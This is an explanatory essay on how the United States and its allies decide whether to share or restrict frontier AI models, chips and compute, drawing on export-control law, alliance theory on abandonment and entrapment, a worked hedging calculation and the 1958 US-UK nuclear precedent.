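# How Allies Decide Whether to Share or Restrict Advanced AI and Computing Power

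## What allies share: chips, models and military systems

Allied states trade weapons, intelligence and technology, and in the 2020s they also began trading advanced AI models, the chips that run them, and the skill to build both. The United States is the main supplier. A government that relies on American protection, such as Japan's or Poland's, has to decide whether its network defenders, armed forces and firms will also use American AI, and how much to spend on alternatives in case the supply stops. The United States has to decide what to supply, to whom and on what conditions. Scholars of alliances call the stronger state the patron. The junior ally is the weaker state, which relies on the patron for protection and, here, for models or chips. Junior allies have long feared that the patron will fail to deliver (abandonment) or will pull them into a conflict over interests they do not fully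 share (entrapment).

Cyber defence is the clearest reason to treat access to advanced AI models as a security question rather than ordinary purchasing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. By July, the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in six or seven out of ten attempts. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses these results to argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, because defenders without them face attackers who have models nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski expect most of the danger to come later, though. Poor basic security still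 explains most successful break-ins, and much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patch comes first, does not need the best model.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind consists of weights, a very long list of numbers. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them, so a country given a finished model would still need chips to run it.

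A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Most users reach one through hosted access, sending questions to the supplier's data centre and receiving answers while the weights stay there. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single hard disk, but running the model takes many expensive chips working together.

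### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips through customs records, puts the US share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself (figures of October 2026). The US share is still growing. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives 78% for the first half of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski repeat a common figure, that the two countries together control about 90%. That total agrees with an earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters, which found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. Because one count covers clusters and the other imported chips, the gap between 90% and 82% does not mean that the rest of the world has caught up.

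The allies have very little computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less than one cluster that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the power of one widely used Nvidia chip. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, an ally whose stock of chips stays the same loses more than two-thirds of its share of the world total in a year.

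Models are even scarcer outside the United States and China, which produced all fifty of the top-ranked ones. An ally that wanted to replace American chips with Chinese ones would find few available, because Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### What the recipient holds and what the supplier can take back

"Sharing AI" covers at least six different transactions. The table runs from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

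| What the supplier shares | What the recipient holds | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Temporary access to an unreleased model, and its own test results | The access, but not the results |
| Hosted access | An account and a connection | Everything except past answers |
| Rented computing capacity | A contract for time on another party's machines | The machine time, and anything the tenant stored only there |
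| Exported chips | The hardware | Future deliveries, repairs and support, but hardly the chips |
| Weights | A file that it can copy | Later versions only |
| Know-how | Trained people and working methods | Nothing |

Testing rights come first because the recipient's daily business does not depend on them. They are valuable because a government that examines a model early learns what attackers may soon be able to do. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before its release. Allies also take part in testing. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

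Most allied governments and firms use hosted access, which a supplier can end for everyone in an afternoon, as Anthropic did with its two strongest models in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. Customers who rent computing capacity have somewhat more control, because they choose the model and can run an open-weight one that no laboratory can switch off. But the provider can still close their account, and they must then find other machines.

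With exported chips, the recipient for the first time holds something physical. American officials cannot remove a processor from a data centre in Seoul, but they can put legal pressure on its operator, and they claim authority over chips long after delivery. According to a legal note on Mondaq, guidance from mid-2026 means that legitimate data-centre operators may keep using and servicing advanced chips they already hold "until further notice". It is doubtful how far this authority reaches in practice. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute China has. The supplier still gains an advantage over time, because newer chips quickly overtake old ones and a recipient that gets no more deliveries falls behind.

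Sharing chips also leaves the supplier with fewer for its own use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build data centres. A chip that goes to an ally is therefore one that an American firm has to do without. When a developer shares a copy of a model's weights, it keeps the original and loses only exclusivity.

That exclusivity is lost permanently, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to keep their own copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, and machines to run them, rather than rely on download pages staying open.

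Know-how is harder to judge. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) treats it as nearly impossible to control and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese firm whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 a little over four months after o1's release. Many observers believe that DeepSeek used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, or picked up ideas from talk among engineers in Silicon Valley. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, count the leading laboratories' accumulated experience among the things that money alone does not buy. Both views can be right, because a result or a trick leaks easily, while the habits of a team that has carried out many large training runs spread mostly when its members move elsewhere.

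The table has no separate row for shared military systems because armed forces build them from the parts it already lists. A soldier may own a GPS receiver, but the signal comes from American satellites, and the United States kept the ability to deny it in a crisis even after it stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000. An ally faces the same risk if its air-defence or intelligence system sends queries to a model in Virginia. It may own every screen and server on its side and still lose the function that matters. If its forces run downloaded weights on their own chips, they keep that function and lose only later improvements. The first question about any joint system is therefore which of its essential parts the patron could withdraw soonest.

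### How export control works

Export control is the patron's main legal tool for chips and, more recently, for models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it under the Export Administration Regulations. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Sending a product on from one foreign country to another, called re-export, can also require an American licence, even when no American takes part in the deal. So can transferring it to a new user within the same country.

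Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the regulations on licences, American conditions can bind foreign buyers and users as well as the exporter. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and the exporter must tell the foreign buyer and the end user which conditions apply to them. If BIS licenses chips for a data centre in Warsaw on condition that certain customers cannot use them, the operator has to turn those customers away. BIS can also revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice.

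The departments of Defense, State and Energy may review applications, and a dispute among them can go all the way to the President. The rules set a 90-day limit, which can be paused for several reasons. One pause that matters to allies occurs when the State Department asks the buyer's government for an assurance about how the product will be used, which it can do if BIS would otherwise refuse the application. BIS may also check a foreign recipient before it decides, and it takes into account whether the host government blocks the check. An ally's cooperation is therefore already part of the procedure, at least for goods that go through it.

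Some licence requirements depend on who owns the buyer rather than on where the chips are going. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that advanced chips sent anywhere outside the United States need a licence if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany therefore needs American permission for chips that a neighbouring German company might buy freely.

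BIS normally controls exports through published rules and lists that apply to everyone, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. According to BIS (2024) guidance to industry, the letter specifies which items or activities now need a licence and how the bureau will judge applications. It can cover products that no rule previously controlled, and ignoring it carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade newsletter, reports that BIS sent letters to chip companies in 2022 before its first broad restrictions on chip sales to China. Nvidia received such letters again in 2025. The Anthropic order of June 2026 also took this form, and HSF Kramer calls it the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

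A letter is harder for allies to deal with than a published rule, which gives their governments time to read it and lobby. The letter goes only to the supplier and takes effect at once, so an ally may first learn of it when the service stops.

### Who decides

At least four parties on the patron's side influence the supply. The government grants or refuses licences. The laboratory decides which models to offer, to whom and for what uses. The cloud firm owns the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, and Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The fourth party is the chipmaker. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of world capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates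 almost every leading AI chip. The patron's own supply therefore depends on Taiwan, which itself looks to Washington for protection.

Allies can still rent some computing capacity for now. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is held outside the top laboratories, though their share is growing and could become much larger within a few years. An ally that hopes to rent capacity later may have to wait behind the laboratories.

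Decisions are also split within the junior ally, where the defence ministry and cyber agency choose some systems, but banks, hospitals and power companies choose many more, usually without asking the government. Having a data centre or an AI firm at home does not by itself establish government control, as Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report*. They sorted AI-related activities by where the owner has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss-based companies hold nine recorded positions in the supply chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has four on its territory and one through its own firms.

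Governments find it harder to make promises to each other about technology that private companies supply. A government can order its air force to fly a squadron it has pledged, but it cannot as easily order a company to keep selling a model at a tolerable price or to stay solvent. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are less credible than those about satellite navigation because AI firms answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. A firm may also object to what the customer wants to do. Anthropic tried to limit how the US military could use its models, and the government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. An allied ministry cannot assume that a company will accept its intended uses if the company contests those of its own defence department.

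American laboratories, however, earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to keep serving foreign customers, perhaps stronger than any diplomat's. The June 2026 order still overrode that interest. An ally that wants a dependable supply needs the patron's government to commit to not forbidding the service and the firm to commit to providing it. In 2026, ordinary commercial contracts usually offered no remedy when the government intervened.

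## Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

An ally that builds its cyber defence on American models is relying on the supply continuing. It therefore has to judge American intentions and what the United States will want in return for remaining a reliable supplier. Political scientists studied this kind of dependence on troops and treaties long before anyone exported an AI model. Most of them build on an argument Glenn Snyder made in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984).

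The original security dilemma concerns rivals. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motives and arm as well, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. Snyder found a similar dilemma between allies. He credited the concepts of abandonment and entrapment to Michael Mandelbaum, who had used them in a 1981 book on nuclear weapons.

### Snyder's argument

Snyder argues that states sign alliance treaties in peacetime because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions and because, since about 1870, wars have started too quickly for anyone to find allies once the fighting begins. Even after signing, each member wonders whether the other would come to its aid, because no court can make an ally fight and interests that matched at signing may later diverge.

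A state can lower the risk of abandonment by drawing closer to its ally. It can back the ally in disputes, promise help in more situations, or station troops where an attack would involve them from the first day. The ally then has less reason to look for another partner. But the same steps make entrapment more likely. An ally that counts on support may take a harder line with its opponent. If their quarrel becomes a war, the state finds it harder to stay out because its commitment has left it with fewer alternatives.

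Keeping an ally at a distance has the opposite effects. A state that leaves its help in doubt can restrain its ally and remain free to stay out of its conflicts, but the ally may decide that the alliance is worth little and make a deal with another state. No level of commitment removes both dangers, so a government has to choose which one it would rather accept.

The choice is harder because the adversary also reacts to what a state promises its ally. A firm, explicit promise impresses an opponent, but Snyder argues that a weak and ambiguous one gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, avoided a clear commitment either way, and his eventual warning to Germany came too late to affect German decisions. Historians disagree about whether an earlier warning would have prevented the war. Germany did the opposite that month, giving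 Austria-Hungary unconditional backing against Serbia, known as the "blank cheque". A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that this removed every reason Austria-Hungary had for restraint.

With AI, a junior ally draws closer to its patron by moving its ministries onto the patron's models, connecting its forces to shared systems or adopting the patron's export controls. It keeps its distance by paying for alternatives. Snyder treats each state as a single rational actor and deliberately leaves out domestic politics. That simplification matters more for AI than it did for troops, because a laboratory or a cloud firm can end an ally's access without any government deciding to abandon that ally.

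### What tilts the choice

Snyder gives most weight to relative dependence. The state that needs the alliance more fears abandonment more, and it will run a greater risk of entrapment to keep its partner. Before 1914, in his account, Russia had the advantage over France, and France over Britain. France therefore tightened its alliance with Russia by promising more itself, and tightened its link with Britain by getting the British to promise more.

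Snyder also separates two kinds of dependence. A state is directly dependent if it needs its ally's help when attacked. It is indirectly dependent if it needs to keep the ally out of an adversary's control, even if the ally could never help it in return. The stronger partner's dependence is usually more indirect than direct. During the Cold War, Western Europe needed American forces, and the United States needed Western Europe to stay out of Soviet hands. Snyder thought this mutual dependence made the dilemma milder in a world of two blocs than it had been before 1914. NATO's members could quarrel for years because neither the Americans nor the Europeans seriously expected the other to leave.

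This comfort may not extend to AI. The United States has a strong reason to defend Japan because it wants to keep Japan out of China's control, but it can defend Japan without supplying its newest model. A patron's indirect dependence on an ally is therefore good evidence that it will send troops, but much weaker evidence that it will keep supplying software. In June 2026, access to Anthropic's models was cut off while the military alliance stayed intact.

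Shared interests reduce both fears. If two allies want the same thing from the same opponent, each has its own reasons to fight, so each has less to fear from being abandoned or dragged into a war it doesn't want. But allies that face the same opponent may still have different stakes, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*. South Korea and the United States both oppose North Korea's nuclear weapons, though only South Korea's capital is within range of North Korean artillery.

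The effect of a commitment's wording is less clear. By Snyder's logic, an explicit promise eases the fear of abandonment, while a vague one preserves freedom of action. *Entente versus Alliance* supports vagueness with a formal model in which states facing a large threat can do better with an entente, a loose understanding under which military support is possible but not promised. By contrast, the historical study *How to entrap your protector* (2024) finds that a weaker state can entrap a stronger one most easily under an informal arrangement, because nobody has defined where the protector's commitment ends. The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 fits this finding. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict*, Washington had deliberately kept its commitment to Taiwan vague to avoid a war that Taipei might start, and the Chinese shelling of two Taiwanese islands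 exposed the limits of that policy.

The two findings are compatible if vagueness affects the two sides of an unequal alliance differently. A patron with other partners can use a vague promise to keep its ally cautious. A junior ally usually cannot do the same, and if it depends on a supply of AI models, vagueness mostly means it cannot tell when the supply will end.

### Security in exchange for autonomy

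Snyder explains how allies manage their fears, but not why a strong state would accept a weak one as an ally. The older explanation, that states ally to combine their forces, works poorly for an alliance between the United States and a country whose army adds almost nothing. In *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), James Morrow proposed that the two sides gain different things. The weaker state gains security, meaning a better chance of keeping what it has. The stronger state gains autonomy, meaning more freedom to make the changes it wants abroad. In return, the weaker state gives up some autonomy, for example by hosting bases or following the patron's foreign policy.

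Morrow's theory of exchange predicts that unequal alliances will last. Two equals who pool their forces may part when one grows or declines, whereas a patron and a junior ally can keep trading as long as each wants what the other offers. A blogger's reading notes, *literature review balance of power and* (2011), give the numbers from Morrow's data. States formed 26 equal and 16 unequal alliances in the nineteenth century, and 62 equal and 60 unequal alliances in the twentieth. In both centuries the unequal ones lasted longer on average. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since weak states may also stay because they have no other ally to turn to.

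When Poland accepts the conditions on an American chip licence, it gets the chips and gives up some control over who uses them, which is the kind of exchange Morrow's model describes. The model also shows why the patron's demands do not by themselves amount to bad faith, since the junior ally agreed to give up something and the dispute is usually about how much.

### Telling entrapment from its neighbours

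Writers on alliances use several terms, not always consistently, for the ways one state's commitments can lead it into another's conflict. The table pairs each term with a question that helps identify it in a real case.

| Term | What happens | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Entrapment | An ally draws a state into a conflict over interests that the state does not share, or shares only in part | Would the state have joined this conflict for its own reasons? |
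| Entanglement | An alliance commitment obliges a state to act, whether or not the ally behaved recklessly | Would the state have stayed out if it had made no commitment? |
| Chain-ganging | Alliances are so tight that one member's decision pulls the others into war | Could the other members still refuse after the first one moved? |
| Emboldenment | An ally takes more risks because it expects support | Would the ally have been more careful alone? |

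Emboldenment describes how an ally behaves, so it can occur without entrapment. The emboldened ally may get its way, back down or end up fighting alone. Promises of support also affect the opponent. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* describes a trade-off in earlier research, in which a defensive alliance may prevent some disputes but make the remaining ones more severe, because the defended state feels safe enough to escalate.

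Some scholars define entrapment more narrowly than Snyder did. According to Jennifer Lind's *Article Review 52* (2016), Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) treats entrapment as the subset of entanglement in which the ally's own hawkish behaviour drags a state into war. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, a RAND Corporation evidence review by Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021), adds the condition that the ally behaved aggressively because the commitment emboldened it. Each added condition excludes cases, so a finding that entrapment is rare depends partly on the definition used.

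The Iraq war of 2003 tests these distinctions. Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops for the invasion, and Japan and South Korea sent soldiers afterwards, but no treaty obliged them to take part. Being an American ally did not automatically draw a country into the war either. France, Germany and Canada refused to join and remained allies, and Turkey's parliament rejected a proposal to let American troops cross the country. It is also implausible that Polish support emboldened Washington to invade.

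Entrapment in Snyder's broad sense is harder to rule out. Poland had been in NATO for four years and had little at stake in Iraq, but its history with Russia made American goodwill very important to it. South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, defended his deployment partly as a way to keep American cooperation over North Korea. Both governments knew what they were joining and had time to decline. They sent soldiers to help secure American support for their own defense, so fear of abandonment explains their choice better than entrapment does.

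One test is to ask what such a government would have done if American protection had been certain whether or not it joined the war. If it would have stayed out, it joined because it feared abandonment. If it would have joined anyway, it acted from interest or conviction, as the British government of the time may have. A clear case of entrapment would require an event that left the government no choice, such as an enemy strike on American bases in a country that wanted to stay out of the war.

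The two fears have different remedies. An ally that joins wars out of fear of abandonment needs firmer assurances, or enough capacity of its own to be able to refuse. An ally that fears entrapment needs some control over what happens on its territory and in its systems. A government that adopts the patron's export controls only to keep its access to models is in roughly Poland's position in 2003, and a veto over shared military systems would not help it.

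### How often allies drag each other into war

*The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Michael Beckley, 2015) provides the largest count of how often alliances drew a country, in this case the United States, into conflicts that it would otherwise have avoided. It examines all 188 militarised disputes involving the United States between 1948 and 2010, and finds some evidence that an alliance played a part in 18 of them, just under a tenth. These belonged to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

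Beckley then examined the five episodes and found even this evidence mixed. The United States had other motives in each of them, and in some it limited its support or let its allies hold it back. Outside these five, he found at least four cases in which alliances prevented American escalation, and another seven in which the United States broke a security commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. He argues that American governments carefully protect their freedom of action by writing loopholes into treaties and keeping many allies whose demands offset one another. He blames the unwise wars the United States did fight on its own leaders, who he says defined American interests too broadly.

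Beckley counts a case only if an alliance led American leaders away from the national interest. Lind argues that this definition can exclude real entanglement, because leaders may come to see the alliance itself, and a reputation for keeping promises, as part of the national interest. American officials defended the Vietnam War partly as proof of their reliability to Japan and NATO, even though the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Beckley calls this self-entrapment, while Lind considers it the usual form of entanglement. She also notes that he scrutinised only the 18 disputes that looked suspicious. The other 170 include the Korean War and the crises over Berlin and Cuba, in which American officials worried a great deal about what their allies would think.

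Priebe and colleagues take a middle position. They conclude that entanglement contributed to the American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and to two crises in the Taiwan Strait, though it was never the only cause. But they report that scholars have found no case of entrapment, as they narrowly define it, in an American war. Kim's title is thus a fair summary of the American record, in which commitments have contributed to wars but reckless allies have rarely been the reason.

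The record before 1945 is less reassuring. *How to entrap your protector* describes how the Ottoman Empire pulled Britain towards the Crimean War in the 1850s by deliberately putting itself in danger of defeat and trying to influence British domestic politics. According to the paper, this can succeed only if the arrangement is informal and the protector gains an advantage over other great powers from the weaker state's loyalty. Rivalry with China may now be restoring the second condition, since Washington has more to lose than it did in the 1990s if an ally changes sides.

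All of these findings concern how often a weak state drags a strong one into war. A junior ally needs to know how often the reverse happens, which a list of American disputes doesn't show. The United States can conclude from Beckley's count that Poland is unlikely to drag it into a war, but Poland can't draw the same conclusion about the United States. Beckley notes that in many cases American policymakers were the main advocates of intervention and cajoled reluctant allies into joining, which is what a junior ally would worry about.

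### The same alliance from the other side

Peh and colleagues think the usual view, that strong allies fear entrapment and weak ones fear abandonment, is true only in relative terms. A patron worries more about entrapment mainly because it worries so little about abandonment, and it has the means to refuse a war it does not want. A junior ally has more to fear on both counts, because it can neither make the patron stay nor easily escape a conflict the patron starts. Kim's article gives the example of Japan, which hosted American bases in the late 1950s and feared that they would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. The security treaty gave Tokyo no way to influence what the Americans did.

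Junior allies can still try to reduce the risk of entrapment while staying in the alliance. Peh and colleagues study South Korea in three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. They describe how South Korea consulted the United States and stated the limits of its support, sought other countries' backing for a peaceful solution, and made offers to North Korea. It combined each step with a display of loyalty so that the United States would not see it as desertion. Japan did something similar in the 1991 Gulf War, when it contributed money but refused to send combat troops.

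Washington judges the same alliances by other standards. In *Legacy or Liability?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assessed how useful seven American alliances are against China. They graded each ally as very, somewhat or not important in eight areas, including keeping advanced technology from China, producing chips and providing bases. They acknowledge that these grades are subjective. They also assessed the risk that each ally would draw the United States into a conflict.

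Japan did best, with the top grade in seven of the eight areas and a low risk. Australia offers less but poses the least risk of any American ally in the Indo-Pacific. Chivvis and colleagues see more danger in South Korea, where a war with the North could also involve China, and in the Philippines, because of its disputes in the South China Sea. France, Germany and Britain can add little military force in Asia but could help with technology and diplomacy. The audit also contains a reply to Beckley's point that past cases are rare. If the United States is losing power relative to its rivals, they may provoke more crises, and Washington may take more risks to prove that it will still keep its promises, which would make the past a poor guide.

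An alliance can be low-risk for the United States and high-risk for the ally. Japan hosts more American military personnel than any other country, and half of them are on Okinawa, about 400 miles from Taiwan. An American war over Taiwan would reach Japan early, whether or not the Japanese government had wanted it. The government therefore cannot use the audit to judge how safe the alliance is for Japan. The audit is more useful for judging bargaining power, because an ally that Washington rates highly in seven areas has better reason to expect continued supply than one that offers mainly its location.

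Doubts about a patron also affect how closely an ally wants to integrate its forces with the patron's. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Koreans and varied how reliable the alliance partner appeared. When the partner appeared unreliable, respondents trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration. This is public opinion in one country, and governments do not always follow it. Still, it suggests that if a patron cuts off one service, its allies may be less willing to join others.

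### A worked choice between relying and hedging

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two fears combine in one decision. Suppose a junior ally is deciding how to obtain AI for its government and armed forces over the next few years. It can rely fully on the patron's models and shared systems, or it can hedge by staying in the alliance while paying for alternatives in case the alliance fails.

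Access to the patron's AI is worth 100 units to the ally. A cut-off would cost it 400, and the probability of one is p. Entrapment in a war through the shared systems would cost 1,000, with a probability of 2%, so the expected loss from entrapment is 20. The value of relying is therefore

100 − 20 − 400p = 80 − 400p.

Hedging costs 30. Because the ally then has something to fall back on, a cut-off costs it only 150. It is also less tied to the patron's military systems, so the probability of entrapment falls to 1% and the expected loss to 10. But hedging looks disloyal, and the patron becomes more likely to cut the ally off, by 3 percentage points. The value of hedging is

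100 − 30 − 10 − 150(p + 0.03) = 55.5 − 150p.

Relying and hedging are worth the same when 24.5 = 250p, where the probability of a cut-off, p, is 9.8%. If the ally puts that risk at 5%, relying is worth 60 and hedging 48, so it should rely. At 20%, relying is worth nothing and hedging is worth 25.5.

The calculation keeps the risk of entrapment at 2% however unreliable the patron becomes. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* gives a reason to doubt that unreliability lowers this risk: a state with an unreliable ally still bears the whole risk of entrapment, along with a higher risk of abandonment.

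To show how reliable the 9.8% threshold is, the next table gives its value when each assumption is halved or doubled and the others are left unchanged.

| Assumption (starting value) | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a cut-off without a hedge (400) | 49.0% | 3.8% |
| Loss from a cut-off with a hedge (150) | 6.8% | 29.0% |
| Cost of the hedge (30) | 3.8% | 21.8% |
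| Cost of entrapment (1,000) | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| Extra risk of a cut-off from looking disloyal (3 points) | 8.9% | 11.6% |

The threshold depends most on the loss from an unprepared cut-off. If that loss is 200 instead of 400, the ally should rely on the patron unless a cut-off is about as likely as not. If it is 800, a 4% risk is enough to justify the hedge. Entrapment has the largest cost in the example but only a modest effect on the threshold, because hedging lowers its probability by just one percentage point. The value of access has no effect because the ally has access in both cases, so the usefulness of the patron's models is not an argument for or against hedging. A ministry would learn more by switching the service off for a day and counting what stops working.

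The penalty for disloyalty matters less than one might expect, because hedging makes a cut-off more likely but also reduces the harm it would do. At a starting risk of 20%, hedging remains the better choice unless it raises the risk to 40%. This holds only if the patron withdraws AI and nothing else. Suppose that hedging also raises the chance of losing the patron's military protection by one percentage point, and that this would be a loss of 2,000. The value of hedging then falls by 20, and the risk of cut-off above which hedging is worthwhile rises from 9.8% to 17.8%. An ally with American troops on its soil may therefore reasonably decide not to hedge, even when the same risk would persuade a country with less to lose to do so.

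## Why a leading power shares or withholds

A junior ally deciding whether to hedge is really guessing at the patron's next decision, and the patron has its own costs and gains to weigh. Washington can let Japan's network defenders use its strongest models, sell Japan chips while keeping the models at home, or refuse both. It gains from sharing when

S + R + I > pD + L + E.

S is the value to the patron of a stronger ally. For example, if Japanese ports and power grids can withstand a cyberattack, they can keep supporting American forces. R is revenue. I is influence, such as the ally's willingness to adopt American standards or turn down a Chinese supplier. The remaining terms count against sharing. p is the probability that the shared technology reaches an adversary and D is the damage if it does, so pD is the expected harm from leaks. L is the leverage the patron loses because it can no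 longer bargain with something the ally already has. E is the expected harm from emboldening the ally.

Each term measures the difference between sharing and refusing, so the result depends on what the ally would do after a refusal. If Japan could find nothing comparable elsewhere, refusal would leave it weaker, and S is large. If Japan could get a similar model from China or build one, American supply would add little to its strength, but the United States would lose influence by refusing. Much of the argument over AI exports is about whether a country that was refused could find or build a substitute.

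Both p and L also depend on the form of sharing. They are highest for weights, while hosted access can make L negative, because once an ally depends on a service, the patron can threaten to withdraw it. A patron that cares about control should therefore prefer hosted access and reserve weights for allies that cannot use hosted access, such as forces that expect to lose their connection in a war. The inequality also treats the patron as one actor, but companies receive the revenue while others bear most of the harm from a leak, so companies will usually want to share more than their government does.

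### Why patrons strengthen their allies

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated an alliance's defence as a public good. If the alliance deters an attack, every member is safer, including those that paid little, and one member's safety takes nothing away from another's. The largest member has the most to lose and would buy a good deal of defence even on its own, so the smaller ones can spend less and still get most of the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger economies spent a larger share of their income on defence in 1964.

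The theory explains both why a patron values a stronger ally and why it will usually think the ally does too little. Hosted AI differs from deterrence in that the supplier can exclude a single customer. The United States cannot easily leave one NATO member undefended without weakening deterrence for its neighbours, but it can cut off one member's access to hosted AI. Some of the benefit is still public, though. If Polish cyber defenders use an American model to find a flaw in widely used software and report it, American hospitals running that software become safer too.

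Washington now expects its European allies to take primary responsibility for the conventional defence of their continent so that American forces can move elsewhere, according to Defence24's *NATO 3.0 is taking shape*. In November 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, named Poland, Germany, Romania and Finland as the kind of ally he wants. An ally that must fight with less American help is worth more to the United States if it is well equipped, so this policy raises S. The policy fits badly with restricting the best cyber models in the same countries.

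A patron can also strengthen an ally to avoid promising to fight for it. In *To Arm or to Ally?* (2016), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Alexander Lanoszka and Zack Cooper argue that a patron is more likely to offer a guarantee the more it shares the client's security interests, and more likely to send arms if the client could not deter its main local enemy alone. They study American policy towards Israel, which received weapons without a defence treaty, and Taiwan, which had a treaty until 1980 and then relied on arms sales and a deliberately vague American position.

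AI exports do not follow this pattern closely. The United Arab Emirates has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, yet in 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati money and energy explain the deal better than the local military balance does. Research on arms sales is more useful for understanding control. Fighter aircraft need spare parts, which gives the supplier decades of control that it would not have over an AI model's weights after sharing them.

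Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) deals with technology that is even harder to take back. He studied why states gave sensitive nuclear help, such as bomb designs or enrichment plants, to countries without nuclear weapons. States rarely helped a country over which they could project military power, because a nuclear-armed recipient would limit their own freedom of action. They were more likely to help an enemy's enemy, and more likely to help when a superpower could not easily punish them. Kroenig found no evidence that suppliers did it for the money.

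By this reasoning, the United States should be among the countries most reluctant to share anything decisive, since it can project power almost anywhere. But the finding about money may not apply to AI, because governments controlled nuclear technology and sold little of it, while private companies sell AI and lobby for the right to export it. R probably matters more for AI than in Kroenig's nuclear case.

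### How Britain lost and regained American nuclear secrets

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs under a secret wartime agreement. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

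The risk of leaks was real. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, and his arrest helped end talks on resuming cooperation.

The United States reversed its policy in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the previous October, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. In July Congress changed the law to let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" of their own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

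By 1958 the United States had less to lose by sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain. The Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb, so it would have learned less from a leak. Withholding gave the United States little leverage, since Britain already had the weapon, and Sputnik had made a capable ally look more valuable. American refusal had slowed Britain down without stopping it, and the 1958 condition rewarded Britain for going ahead anyway. An ally today might conclude that the way to get frontier models is to come close to building one.

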